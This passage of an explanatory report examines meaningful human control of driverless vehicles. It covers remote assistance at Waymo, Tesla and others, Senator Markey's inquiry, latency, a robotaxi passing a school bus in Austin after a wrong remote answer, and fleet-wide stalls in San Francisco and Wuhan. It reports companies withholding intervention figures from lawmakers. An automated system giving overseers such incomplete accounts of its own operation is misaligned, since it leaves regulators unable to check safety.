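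Tracking fails here because the car's behaviour did not depend on the firefighters' reason for needing the road. The car would have stayed where it was whether the doors were open or shut. The assistant had the right values and would have moved it immediately on seeing the open doors. But tracking also requires the system to respond to the relevant facts, and the system gave the assistant no way to learn that the doors were open. Tracking would still have failed if the lorry had driven off twenty seconds before the alarm, although nobody would have noticed a problem, just as the wolf detector was faulty before anyone showed it a husky in the snow.

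The company or the city could restore tracking at points closer to the event or further from it. The company could widen the assistant's view. It could also mark the station exit on the map as a place where cars must never wait, or the city could send the fleet a signal when the doors open, and neither of these two measures relies on the assistant noticing anything.

Tracing requires two kinds of understanding, and nobody here has both, although all three people are conscientious. The assistant knows that people will expect an explanation but does not know what the screen leaves out. The engineer who chose the camera view knows what it leaves out but assumes that assistants also check a map. The operations manager accepts responsibility for the service but has never looked at the screen. If the company names the assistant as the responsible person, it will have someone to blame but will not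 have any more control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would place part of the duty before the work starts. People who will work with a system should check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers should make that check reasonably easy. The assistant should have been able to find out before the first shift that the screen does not show the side of the road.

A system can also meet one condition without the other. If the manager learns about the blind area and accepts responsibility for it, tracing holds, but the fire engine is still stuck until somebody changes something. Or the driving software might have learned from examples to keep station exits clear, without anybody at the company knowing that it does this or when it would stop. Tracking might then hold for years without tracing, and an update could remove the behaviour without anyone realising.

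### Attempts to measure it

Engineers and inspectors need a way to tell more control from less, even if philosophers leave open how much responsiveness is sufficient. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, extend the proximity scale into a framework for the whole traffic system, mainly for vehicle designers and governments. It helps them see who influences a vehicle and how updates could improve that influence, whether close to the vehicle's behaviour or further from it. The framework separates meaningful control from operational control, which is the ability to work the vehicle's controls. Drivers of automated cars, for example, have taken from 2 to 26 seconds to take over, so a manufacturer that relies on a two-second response gives many of its drivers a duty they cannot perform.

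Calvert and colleagues' framework is a guide to design and does not produce a reading. Researchers at Delft had earlier devised a scoring scheme that does. It asks four questions:

1. Does anyone exercise operational control?
2. Is a human involved?
3. Does a human understand the system?
4. Does a human understand their moral responsibility for it?

Each question gets the best score that anyone achieves on a six-point scale, but no score may exceed the one before it, so the final result is the lowest of the four. A car with both manual and automated modes scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its result was 2 out of 5. One weakness of the method is that the best scores can belong to different people. The company outside the fire station could score well by combining the engineer's knowledge with the manager's sense of responsibility, although the tracing condition requires one person to have both.

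In the Delft doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) tries to build human reasons into driving software. Suryana interviewed experts about the reasons that should shape a manoeuvre, using the example of a car overtaking a cyclist. Several kinds of reason usually applied at once, from social norms to the handling of the vehicle. Suryana then expressed such reasons in a form that software can use and added a supervisory layer to existing planning software. The method scores each possible path against the reasons of each person involved, combines the scores using a separate function for the balance between people, and selects a path. Both the cyclist's need for space and the passenger's wish to arrive can affect the result, and an engineer can see how they affect it.

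Somebody still has to choose the reasons and decide how much each one counts. Putting numbers on the reasons makes these choices easier to inspect and argue about, but does not make them right. Suryana also found that data on a vehicle's behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. If a car gives a cyclist plenty of room, that is not evidence that anyone at the company understands why it did so. One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

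### Does feeling in control mean being in control?

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether drivers' reports of how much control they have match their behaviour. It studied drivers who supervise a partly automated car, so its results do not carry over directly to driverless fleets.

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel while travelling along a simulated country road at a fixed 50 km/h. They repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. Each participant did one run with manual steering and eight with automated steering. In every automated run, the software at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could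 prevent a collision.

The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the software gave way completely when the driver pushed hard enough, and resumed after the driver stopped pushing. After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, felt responsible, and felt that the vehicle understood their intentions.

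The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did, and the data supported one. The more the driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood (p = 0.001, significant even after a strict correction for 15 tests). Another link was statistically significant but the opposite of what they had predicted, since slower reactions to the failure went with a stronger sense of control. The differences between the two steering methods were clearer, as drivers reacted sooner under shared control and had more time to spare before a collision.

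The drivers felt understood because of how the wheel behaved, although the software followed a recorded path and did not adapt to anyone. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for a method, because the sample was small and homogeneous. Even so, the results are a good reason not to measure control by people's sense of it. The remote assistant at the fire station might have rated a screen highly for being clear and responsive, even though it left out the doors.

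### The Delft workshop

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) describes a workshop of 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. They heard a talk about meaningful human control, discussed in groups where it was missing, and broadly agreed on eight issues. Three were mainly about drivers at Levels 2 and 3, who cannot supervise as well as their role demands, receive misleading messages about what their cars can do, and train for the wrong skills. The other five also matter when there is no driver:

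- new types of accident;
- too little backup when something fails;
- unclear responsibility;
- vague regulation;
- commercial pressure that moves faster than the regulators.

The participants' most useful point for driverless services is that nominal liability differs from real responsibility, because a rule can make a party liable for a crash without giving it any practical means of preventing one. They called for "learning communities" in which companies, governments and researchers would work on particular uses such as public transport. They also wanted continuous assessment of drivers and safety certification that covers software updates.

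Eleven people are too few to represent the field, and they had heard the concept explained before anyone asked them where it was lacking. They did not rank the issues, and the findings come from notes on their discussions. According to the paper, people could also recognise the problems without using the concept. The list can reasonably be treated as a set of informed concerns, but it does not show how common each problem is.

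### Three objections

Many engineers and regulators will find the conditions too vague to enforce. "Relevant" reasons and "sufficient" responsiveness are open to interpretation, and the theory includes no rule for whose reasons should take priority. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues further that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action. A measure that tracks the wrong kind of reason would be morally problematic, however precise it is. The defence is that the theory was always meant to depend on context. Courts apply open standards such as "reasonable care" by building up more specific duties, and a regulator could do the same. For example, it could turn "respond to the relevant reasons of emergency services", which is hard to test, into the testable duty to "clear a fire station exit within a set time of the doors opening".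 But this answers the objection only for situations that somebody has foreseen and written a rule for, and a driver's judgement was most valuable in unforeseen ones.

A company might also satisfy the conditions only on paper, by appointing a responsible executive, having that person sign a statement of understanding, and changing nothing else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected this problem. They doubt that a military commander understands a weapon just because the official procedure requires it, and the tracing condition depends on what people actually understand and feel responsible for. But an inspector can't observe understanding directly, and Suryana's result rules out inferring it from the car's behaviour. The inspector would have to question the people involved, for example by asking the executive to predict what a car will do in ten difficult situations and comparing the answers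 with test results. Without some check of this kind, the objection that a company can comply only on paper is a good one.

The most serious objection is that control is worth little if it does not improve safety. If the large reduction in injury-causing crashes that Waymo reports holds up, delaying driverless cars until somebody can trace every decision would leave more people injured in the meantime. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a careful version of this argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that society could accept the same of automated systems, provided they reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each individual low, and fail as rarely as is technically feasible.

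Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they disagree about who decides which ones. Engineers have long experience of what counts as reasonable care for a bridge, but they have no settled standard for software that is hard to predict and whose behaviour depends on several companies. If the experts who build the system also decide when they have been careful enough, they may honestly conclude that nobody is ever to blame. People who cannot be blamed also have less incentive to prevent the next accident.

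That last step is plausible, but it is a causal claim that needs evidence, and the evidence from other forms of transport is mixed. According to Calvert and colleagues, unmanned aircraft have had roughly 100 times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of poorly designed controls and displays. This suggests that poor human control can greatly reduce safety, although these aircraft also developed outside the regular aviation industry and its safety culture. Calvert and colleagues also cite researchers who reviewed 100 shipping accidents and judged that crewless ships would run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would have worse consequences with nobody aboard to respond.

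Driverless taxis could follow the same pattern as the ships, with fewer crashes but more trouble after something goes wrong. They might still be much safer overall, but crash rates don't count every harm. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, which then arrives four minutes late, and somebody dies in the fire, crash rates would not include that death.

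## What can remote staff see, decide and get wrong?

Every major American company that runs driverless vehicles employs remote staff, and at most of these companies the staff can advise a vehicle but cannot drive it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff at Aurora, a driverless lorry company, to a dispatcher advising a human driver. Such advice works well when a car needs someone to check its reading of traffic cones, but in Austin in January 2026 an agent gave a wrong one-word answer and a robotaxi drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

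### A request, step by step

Waymo has given the fullest public account of remote assistance, in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. A request goes roughly like this:

1. The ADS meets something ambiguous, such as cones that could be closing either of two lanes, and sends a question. It sometimes does this even when it could confidently go on without help, as an extra check.
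2. A program assigns the question to a free agent who holds the certificate for that type of request. Agents wait in a common pool and have no particular cars to watch.
3. The agent looks at live pictures from the exterior cameras and at a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the pictures to see how the situation arose.
4. The agent answers. It may be enough to confirm which lane the cones close. In harder cases the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
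5. The ADS compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.

Waymo says its agents take "a matter of seconds", on average, to advise the ADS after it sends a question. The ADS keeps driving or waiting in the meantime, and it often resolves the question before the agent replies. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

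The other companies described variations on this in their letters to Markey. Motional's cars usually stop or slow right down and send a proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces. Its agents have no cameras or microphones inside the car, so they could not tell if a passenger was ill. At Zoox, the agent can see the ADS's planned next move, which should make it easier to notice when an answer will have a bad result.

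Some remote staff do more than answer questions. At Waymo, a senior group called the Event Response Team deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit a schoolchild, who had minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent did a fair part of what a driver would have done, but could not physically help the child.

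### Driving from a distance

Of the seven companies that Markey questioned, only Tesla lets remote staff drive the car. They can also give advice, nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock the doors and reboot the system, and they drive it only if all of that fails. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. A remote worker can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automated driving system grants access. The speed cannot then exceed 10 mph.

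Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The line between advising a car and driving it is less clear than the definitions suggest. For example, an agent might draw a path on a screen with a mouse, which the car follows while braking by itself for obstacles. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) counts this as remote assistance but notes that an earlier survey of the field classed it as remote driving. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's agents are drivers "in a very real sense" even though they do not work the controls. A more useful question is what happens if the agent makes a mistake. If the agent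 draws a bad path, the car can still brake for a pedestrian, but it may go the wrong way down a street.

Remote driving at normal speeds is possible. At Vay, a company operating in Las Vegas, remote drivers use three screens to drive ordinary cars on public streets. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, analysed this driving from August 2023 to October 2024. Two of the three work for Vay, which supported the study. The drivers' control of the car improved with experience up to 600 km. Their average speed levelled off at 21 to 25 km/h after about 400 km.

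Somebody who drives only as a last resort would take a long time to get 400 km of practice. A Tesla employee who moved a stuck car 50 metres at a time would need 8,000 rescues. Tesla trains its staff behind the wheel and in simulated cases, and driving at 10 mph needs less skill than driving at 25 mph. Even so, staff who rarely drive remotely face Bainbridge's problem of the unpractised operator.

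### Fourteen questions to seven companies

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked about the powers of remote staff, how often they intervene, where they work, what licences they hold, how the company screens them for alcohol and drugs, how long messages take, and any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of its remote assistants were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

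*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published on 31 March by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility also claimed confidentiality, and added that comparisons could mislead because companies measure these sessions differently. Tesla and Nuro gave general commercial or security reasons for withholding details. Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%. This shows that the cars have got better at passing obstacles, but not whether the total number of remote interactions has gone up or down.

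Waymo also objected that the number of requests the ADS makes is a poor guide to how well the car drives, because the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. That is a good argument against publishing the raw count alone, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld both numbers, although publishing them together could show how rarely the agents' answers matter.

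Because of this secrecy, old and doubtful figures still circulate. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, whereas Waymo had reported 21 disengagements of its software in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. The two figures may well measure different things, but nobody outside the company can check, and both are too old to describe the present service.

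### Forty-three cars each

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty. Half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

Nobody can supervise 43 cars in city traffic, so the ratio is good evidence that Waymo's cars do not depend on continuous human monitoring. It is much weaker evidence about how often they need help, because it would be 43 whether the agents were nearly idle or close to their limit. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars gave about 400,000 rides a week at the time, or 34 per hour of agent time. If every ride led to one request, and each request took an agent 30 seconds (an assumed figure), the agents would be busy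 for 17 minutes of each hour. Three requests a ride would keep them busy for 51 minutes.

Not every car is on the road at the same time, which makes the true load lighter, but the 70 include the Event Response Team, who may spend a long time on one collision. Requests can also arrive together, most obviously in an outage, when many cars need help at once, and an average doesn't show these peaks.

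In his report, Markey objects to Waymo's Philippine centres because none of the other six companies had remote assistants abroad, and because the assistants there need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo replied that they train on local road rules, have clean driving records and do not handle the most complex emergencies. It also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit the programme in 2025, and the auditors confirmed that Waymo's practices matched an industry consortium's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is better than no outside check, but it does not show how often assistants give wrong answers.

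### How far a car travels during the delay

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. Markey's report gives these figures in milliseconds (ms), with a dash where it has none:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | – |
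| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

A car at 35 mph travels 3.9 metres in 250 milliseconds and 7.8 metres, more than the length of most cars, in 500. If the video took that long to arrive, a remote driver would see the car several metres behind its true position. The command to brake also takes time to reach the car. With Motional's delays, the video and the command would together take 380 milliseconds, and the car would travel nearly 6 metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds was enough to make remote driving worse.

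Tesla's 10 mph speed limit makes sense given the delay in remote control, because a car at that speed travels only 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds. Tesla gave no latency figures, though they would have been the most useful of the seven companies' because only its remote staff can drive the cars directly.

People may cope with moderate delays better than the arithmetic suggests. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025) analyses four experiments in remote driving, three of them in simulators with 114 participants in total. The researchers added 100, 150 or 200 milliseconds to the normal delay, usually without telling the participants, and asked them about comfort and control. The researchers judged performance "good enough" but wanted studies in real traffic.

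Transmission delay matters less when a remote agent is advising a stopped car, because the car travels no distance during the delay and its own sensors go on detecting anything that moves in front of it. The agent also takes much longer to think than the signal takes to travel. If an agent needs five seconds to understand the picture and reply, the extra tenth of a second to reach the Philippines hardly matters. Mutzenich (2022), in a doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need to understand a situation, assumes that they will inevitably know less about it than somebody in the vehicle.

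Latency is therefore probably the weakest of Markey's objections to the overseas centres when a car has stopped, but it matters more when the car is moving. A car at 35 mph travels 78 metres in those five seconds, so the lane the agent recommends may be blocked by the time the answer arrives. Safety then depends on the car checking the advice again. Markey's report acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

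### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A westbound bus had stopped to pick up children in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes each way and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

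An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth vehicle went by in the lane beside it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

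At first, the Waymo car behaved better than the vehicles around it, which presumably all had human drivers. Five of those vehicles passed the bus. The case is still troubling because human help made the Waymo car less safe. If the connection had failed at that moment, the car might well have stayed where it was.

The NTSB's account does not explain the agent's answer. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. An outdated picture, a possibility raised in Markey's report, is also unlikely. The car had already stopped for the bus, and three vehicles had passed before the car sent its question, so a delay of a fraction of a second could hardly have hidden the stop arms. The agent may have misread the picture or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

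The wording of the question may have contributed to the error, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could be an answer to either. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that companies must put remote guidance into a form that a vehicle can interpret safely and unambiguously. What the vehicle sends to the person should be just as clear. Time pressure is another possible factor, because Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, but there is no evidence that it affected this answer.

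Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for a software update after earlier incidents with school buses. In its letter of 17 February, five weeks after the Austin case, it declined to describe any event in which remote assistance played a part, citing confidentiality. The public learned of the agent's mistake from the NTSB on 3 March, though Waymo could argue that an illegal pass without a collision was not the kind of event Markey had asked about.

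### Do vehicles ignore dangerous advice?

All seven companies claimed in some form that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's report treats the Austin case as evidence against that claim. Zoox said its vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality or presented a safety risk. Waymo said only that its ADS "can" reject suggestions, but added that it tests every software release to confirm that the car refuses unsafe paths.

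A car can refuse an unsafe path when its own sensors detect the danger, such as a cyclist on the route an agent proposes. In Austin, the car sent the question because its software could not interpret the signals with confidence, and the agent's answer determined what the car did next. The software had no strong evidence against that answer. Because the road ahead was apparently clear, a collision check would not have given the car a reason to stop.

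The system had no second source to confirm the fact in question. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" could have sent it into a child crossing the road. The software could have required a second agent to confirm any "No", or kept the car still until the bus moved off. The companies' claim may well be true of advice that would cause an immediate collision, and the Austin case does not refute it there, but the claim is false as a general promise about dangerous advice.

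### What the experiments found

Each remote worker in Waymo's system seems to handle one request at a time. Colley and colleagues tested what happens when several arrive together. Their 23 participants, aged 18 to 28 and with no experience of remote control, had two minutes to guide between one and four simulated cars through road works. They used three methods: drawing a path with the mouse, placing a series of points, and choosing one of several paths the computer suggested. Each participant handled 30 requests in all.

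The participants rated their workload at 5.5 out of 20 with one car and 9.5 with four. They also missed more requests with four cars, especially when they had to draw the paths. The cars strayed further from the middle of their lanes too. Averaged across the cars, the deviation rose by about a quarter. Summed across all active cars, it rose roughly fourfold, but it would have done so even if nobody drove any worse, because there were four times as many cars.

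Choosing from suggested paths was easiest. It produced a workload of 6.1, compared with 9.7 for drawing, and kept the cars closer to the middle of their lanes. This supports the way most companies work, where the machine proposes options and a person selects one. But the experiment left out transmission delays, and the computer always had some reasonable paths to offer, so the experiment did not test how well people notice when every option is wrong. The agent in Austin gave the wrong answer to a question that was simpler than anything in this experiment.

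Too little work can be a problem as well as too much. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) examined how many automated vehicles one person can supervise and found that a well-chosen monitoring load can improve decisions and reduce mistaken interventions. In a related experiment, reported in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell gave remote operators a timer for each stationary car and an alert after a car had stood still for ten seconds. As the title indicates, people intervened unnecessarily less often with the alert. An unneeded intervention is also an error, and the agent's reply to the Austin car would have been such an error if the car had been able to hold its position without an answer.

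Better displays may help people understand a scene. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched for hazards facing automated ground vehicles and aircraft. In a questionnaire, they rated their own awareness higher when they had signals they could feel, with or without a visual display, than when they had a visual display alone. The signals did not add to their workload. However, the Delft steering experiment gives reason not to rely on people's ratings of their own awareness.

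Most experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, have studied people in jobs other than remote fleet work. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) found that people monitoring an automated car got worse at detecting hazards over time. Air traffic control is probably the most similar established profession. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of attempts to model and predict such lapses, found that most studies took place in simulators and that none had validated a predictive model on live operational data. Robotaxi companies therefore cannot simply copy a proven limit on working hours.

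May Mobility gives its remote assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, in shifts of under eight hours. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, with lunch and other breaks. Both companies have programmes to manage fatigue, but neither published error rates by hour of shift, which would show whether the longer shifts cause more mistakes.

Waymo avoids much of the vigilance problem because its agents don't have to watch the cars. They wait for a question, deal with it and return to the pool, which is an improvement on the job of Bainbridge's plant operators. But agents see only what the software has flagged. In Austin, the software at least detected that the car might be facing a school bus with its signals on. If it had confidently classified the bus as a parked lorry, it would probably have sent no question, and no agent could have corrected the mistake.

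## Why do many driverless vehicles stop at the same time?

The vehicles in a driverless fleet share software, maps, a network and remote staff, so a problem with any of these can stop many vehicles within minutes. This is called a correlated failure, and it differs from failures among taxi drivers, which usually happen one at a time.

A fleet's average failure rate doesn't show whether its vehicles fail separately or together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 1,000 driverless taxis and that each one stalls in one hour out of every 1,000. If the stalls are independent, about one taxi stalls in a typical hour, and more than six stall in the same hour less than once a year. A couple of tow trucks can handle that. If every stall comes from one shared cause, all 1,000 taxis stop together about once every six weeks and block streets across the city, even though the average is still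 one stalled taxi an hour.

Real fleets are somewhere in between. Human drivers also sometimes fail together, for example on black ice. Shared software also has the great advantage that one repair can reach every car. Still, the mass stoppages in San Francisco in December 2025 and Wuhan in March 2026 had no close equivalent among human taxi drivers.

### A Saturday without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent some time in the affected area.

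Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes it also asks a remote agent to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check out of caution in its early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so they could handle them in most cases.

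The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities commission with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The last entry comes from the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

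| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts to bring some cars back because the power has failed at its own facilities |
| 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
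| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars |
| 8:24 | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

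Waymo did not explain in its filing why the requests surged at five rather than at noon. The sun set at about five, so darkness and evening traffic may have made the junctions harder for the vehicles to interpret.

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not go on without outside help. That is about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually resumed driving itself. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", but that figure is the number of stops, and Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city.

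The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge that delayed its agents' answers to the cars also slowed the hotline. A human driver who blocks an ambulance can hear the siren and the shouting, but here the hotline for getting a blocked road cleared failed at the same time as the cars.

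The city agencies acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Their staff keep records to run services, not to study robotaxis, so they probably missed many incidents. They also found it hard to separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority did not involve driverless vehicles.

Several explanations were possible at first. Axios reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks, which would have cut the cars off from their remote agents. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith considered this explanation, but also that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice, or that requests might have come in faster than the company's system could sort and assign them. Waymo's account fits the last explanation. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like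 an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, because Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the backlog.

Suspending the service stopped new trips, but hundreds of cars still had to park or return to a depot, often through the same dark junctions.

### How a small change creates a long queue

Waymo has not published how often its cars sent requests that evening, so most numbers in the following example are assumed. The exceptions are Waymo's later figure of 70 agents on duty and the number of cars in the blackout, rounded to 800.

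1. Each agent takes 30 seconds to deal with a request, so 70 agents can clear 140 a minute.
2. Another 2,200 cars in other places each send one request an hour, which comes to 37 a minute. That leaves capacity for 103 a minute from the blackout.
3. At first, each of the 800 cars drives for 8 minutes between requests. Adding the half-minute it takes to get an answer, a car sends one request every 8.5 minutes, and all 800 together send 94 a minute. The agents can keep up, and almost no queue forms.
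4. Then the junctions get harder, and each car drives for only 4 minutes between requests. If the agents could still answer at once, the cars would send 178 requests a minute, but the agents have capacity for only 103.
5. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the others send no more than 103 requests a minute. Because each moving car drives for 4 minutes between requests, 412 cars are then moving (103 × 4). Agents are dealing with about 52 more (103 × 0.5).
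6. That leaves about 335 cars standing in the queue. The agents clear 103 a minute, so each car waits for a little over 3 minutes before anyone looks at its request.

The cars sent requests only twice as often, and the agents worked just as fast as before. Yet the number of cars waiting rose from almost none to about two-fifths of those in the blackout. Before the request rate doubled, the agents were already busy about 94% of the time, which would look efficient on an ordinary day but left almost no room for a surge.

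It is sensible for a single car to wait half a minute at a confusing junction while somebody checks. But when hundreds of cars follow the same rule on the same evening, each blocks a lane that other people need, and together they can block a city. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem.

A real queue could be worse than this one because stationary cars hold up traffic and create more of the odd situations that lead to requests. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When that happens, answering a car in the middle of the jam doesn't help until the car at the front moves. The agents would have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo's agents work as a common pool, so a long queue in San Francisco could also delay a car in Phoenix.

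On the same assumptions, about 108 agents could have kept up, and so could the original 70 if they took 15 seconds over each answer. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company can increase remote assistance as demand rises. On 20 December it either did not increase it fast enough or did not increase it by enough.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, would rather remove the check, arguing that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to cross without it. This would shorten the queue more cheaply than hiring agents, but it would also remove a second opinion at junctions where a mistake could cause a collision. The 7,000 successful crossings offer only some support for his proposal, because an agent had approved some of them and Waymo does not say how many.

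### What happened in Wuhan?

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the police about Apollo Go cars stuck in the road. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). The Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), gives only "dozens".

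The share of the fleet that stalled is uncertain. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars, but Sing Tao Headline (2026), a Hong Kong news site, puts it at about 400. A hundred cars would be a tenth of the larger figure and a quarter of the smaller one.

Police said early the next morning that their preliminary judgement was a "system failure", that everyone had got out safely, and that the investigation was continuing. That term could describe a software bug, a crashed server, a lost network or a mistaken command, so the statement confirms a shared cause without identifying it.

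Other accounts are more specific but have less authority:

- Apollo Go's support staff told passengers that the network was at fault.
- An industry insider, whom HK01 (2026) quotes from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, thought that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check.
- An article on the Chinese news site iFeng (2026) states that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It names no source for this.
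- The Taiwanese site NOWnews (2026) attributes a different story to Nikkei Asia and Reuters. In this version, a preliminary investigation found that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop so that they could collect data.

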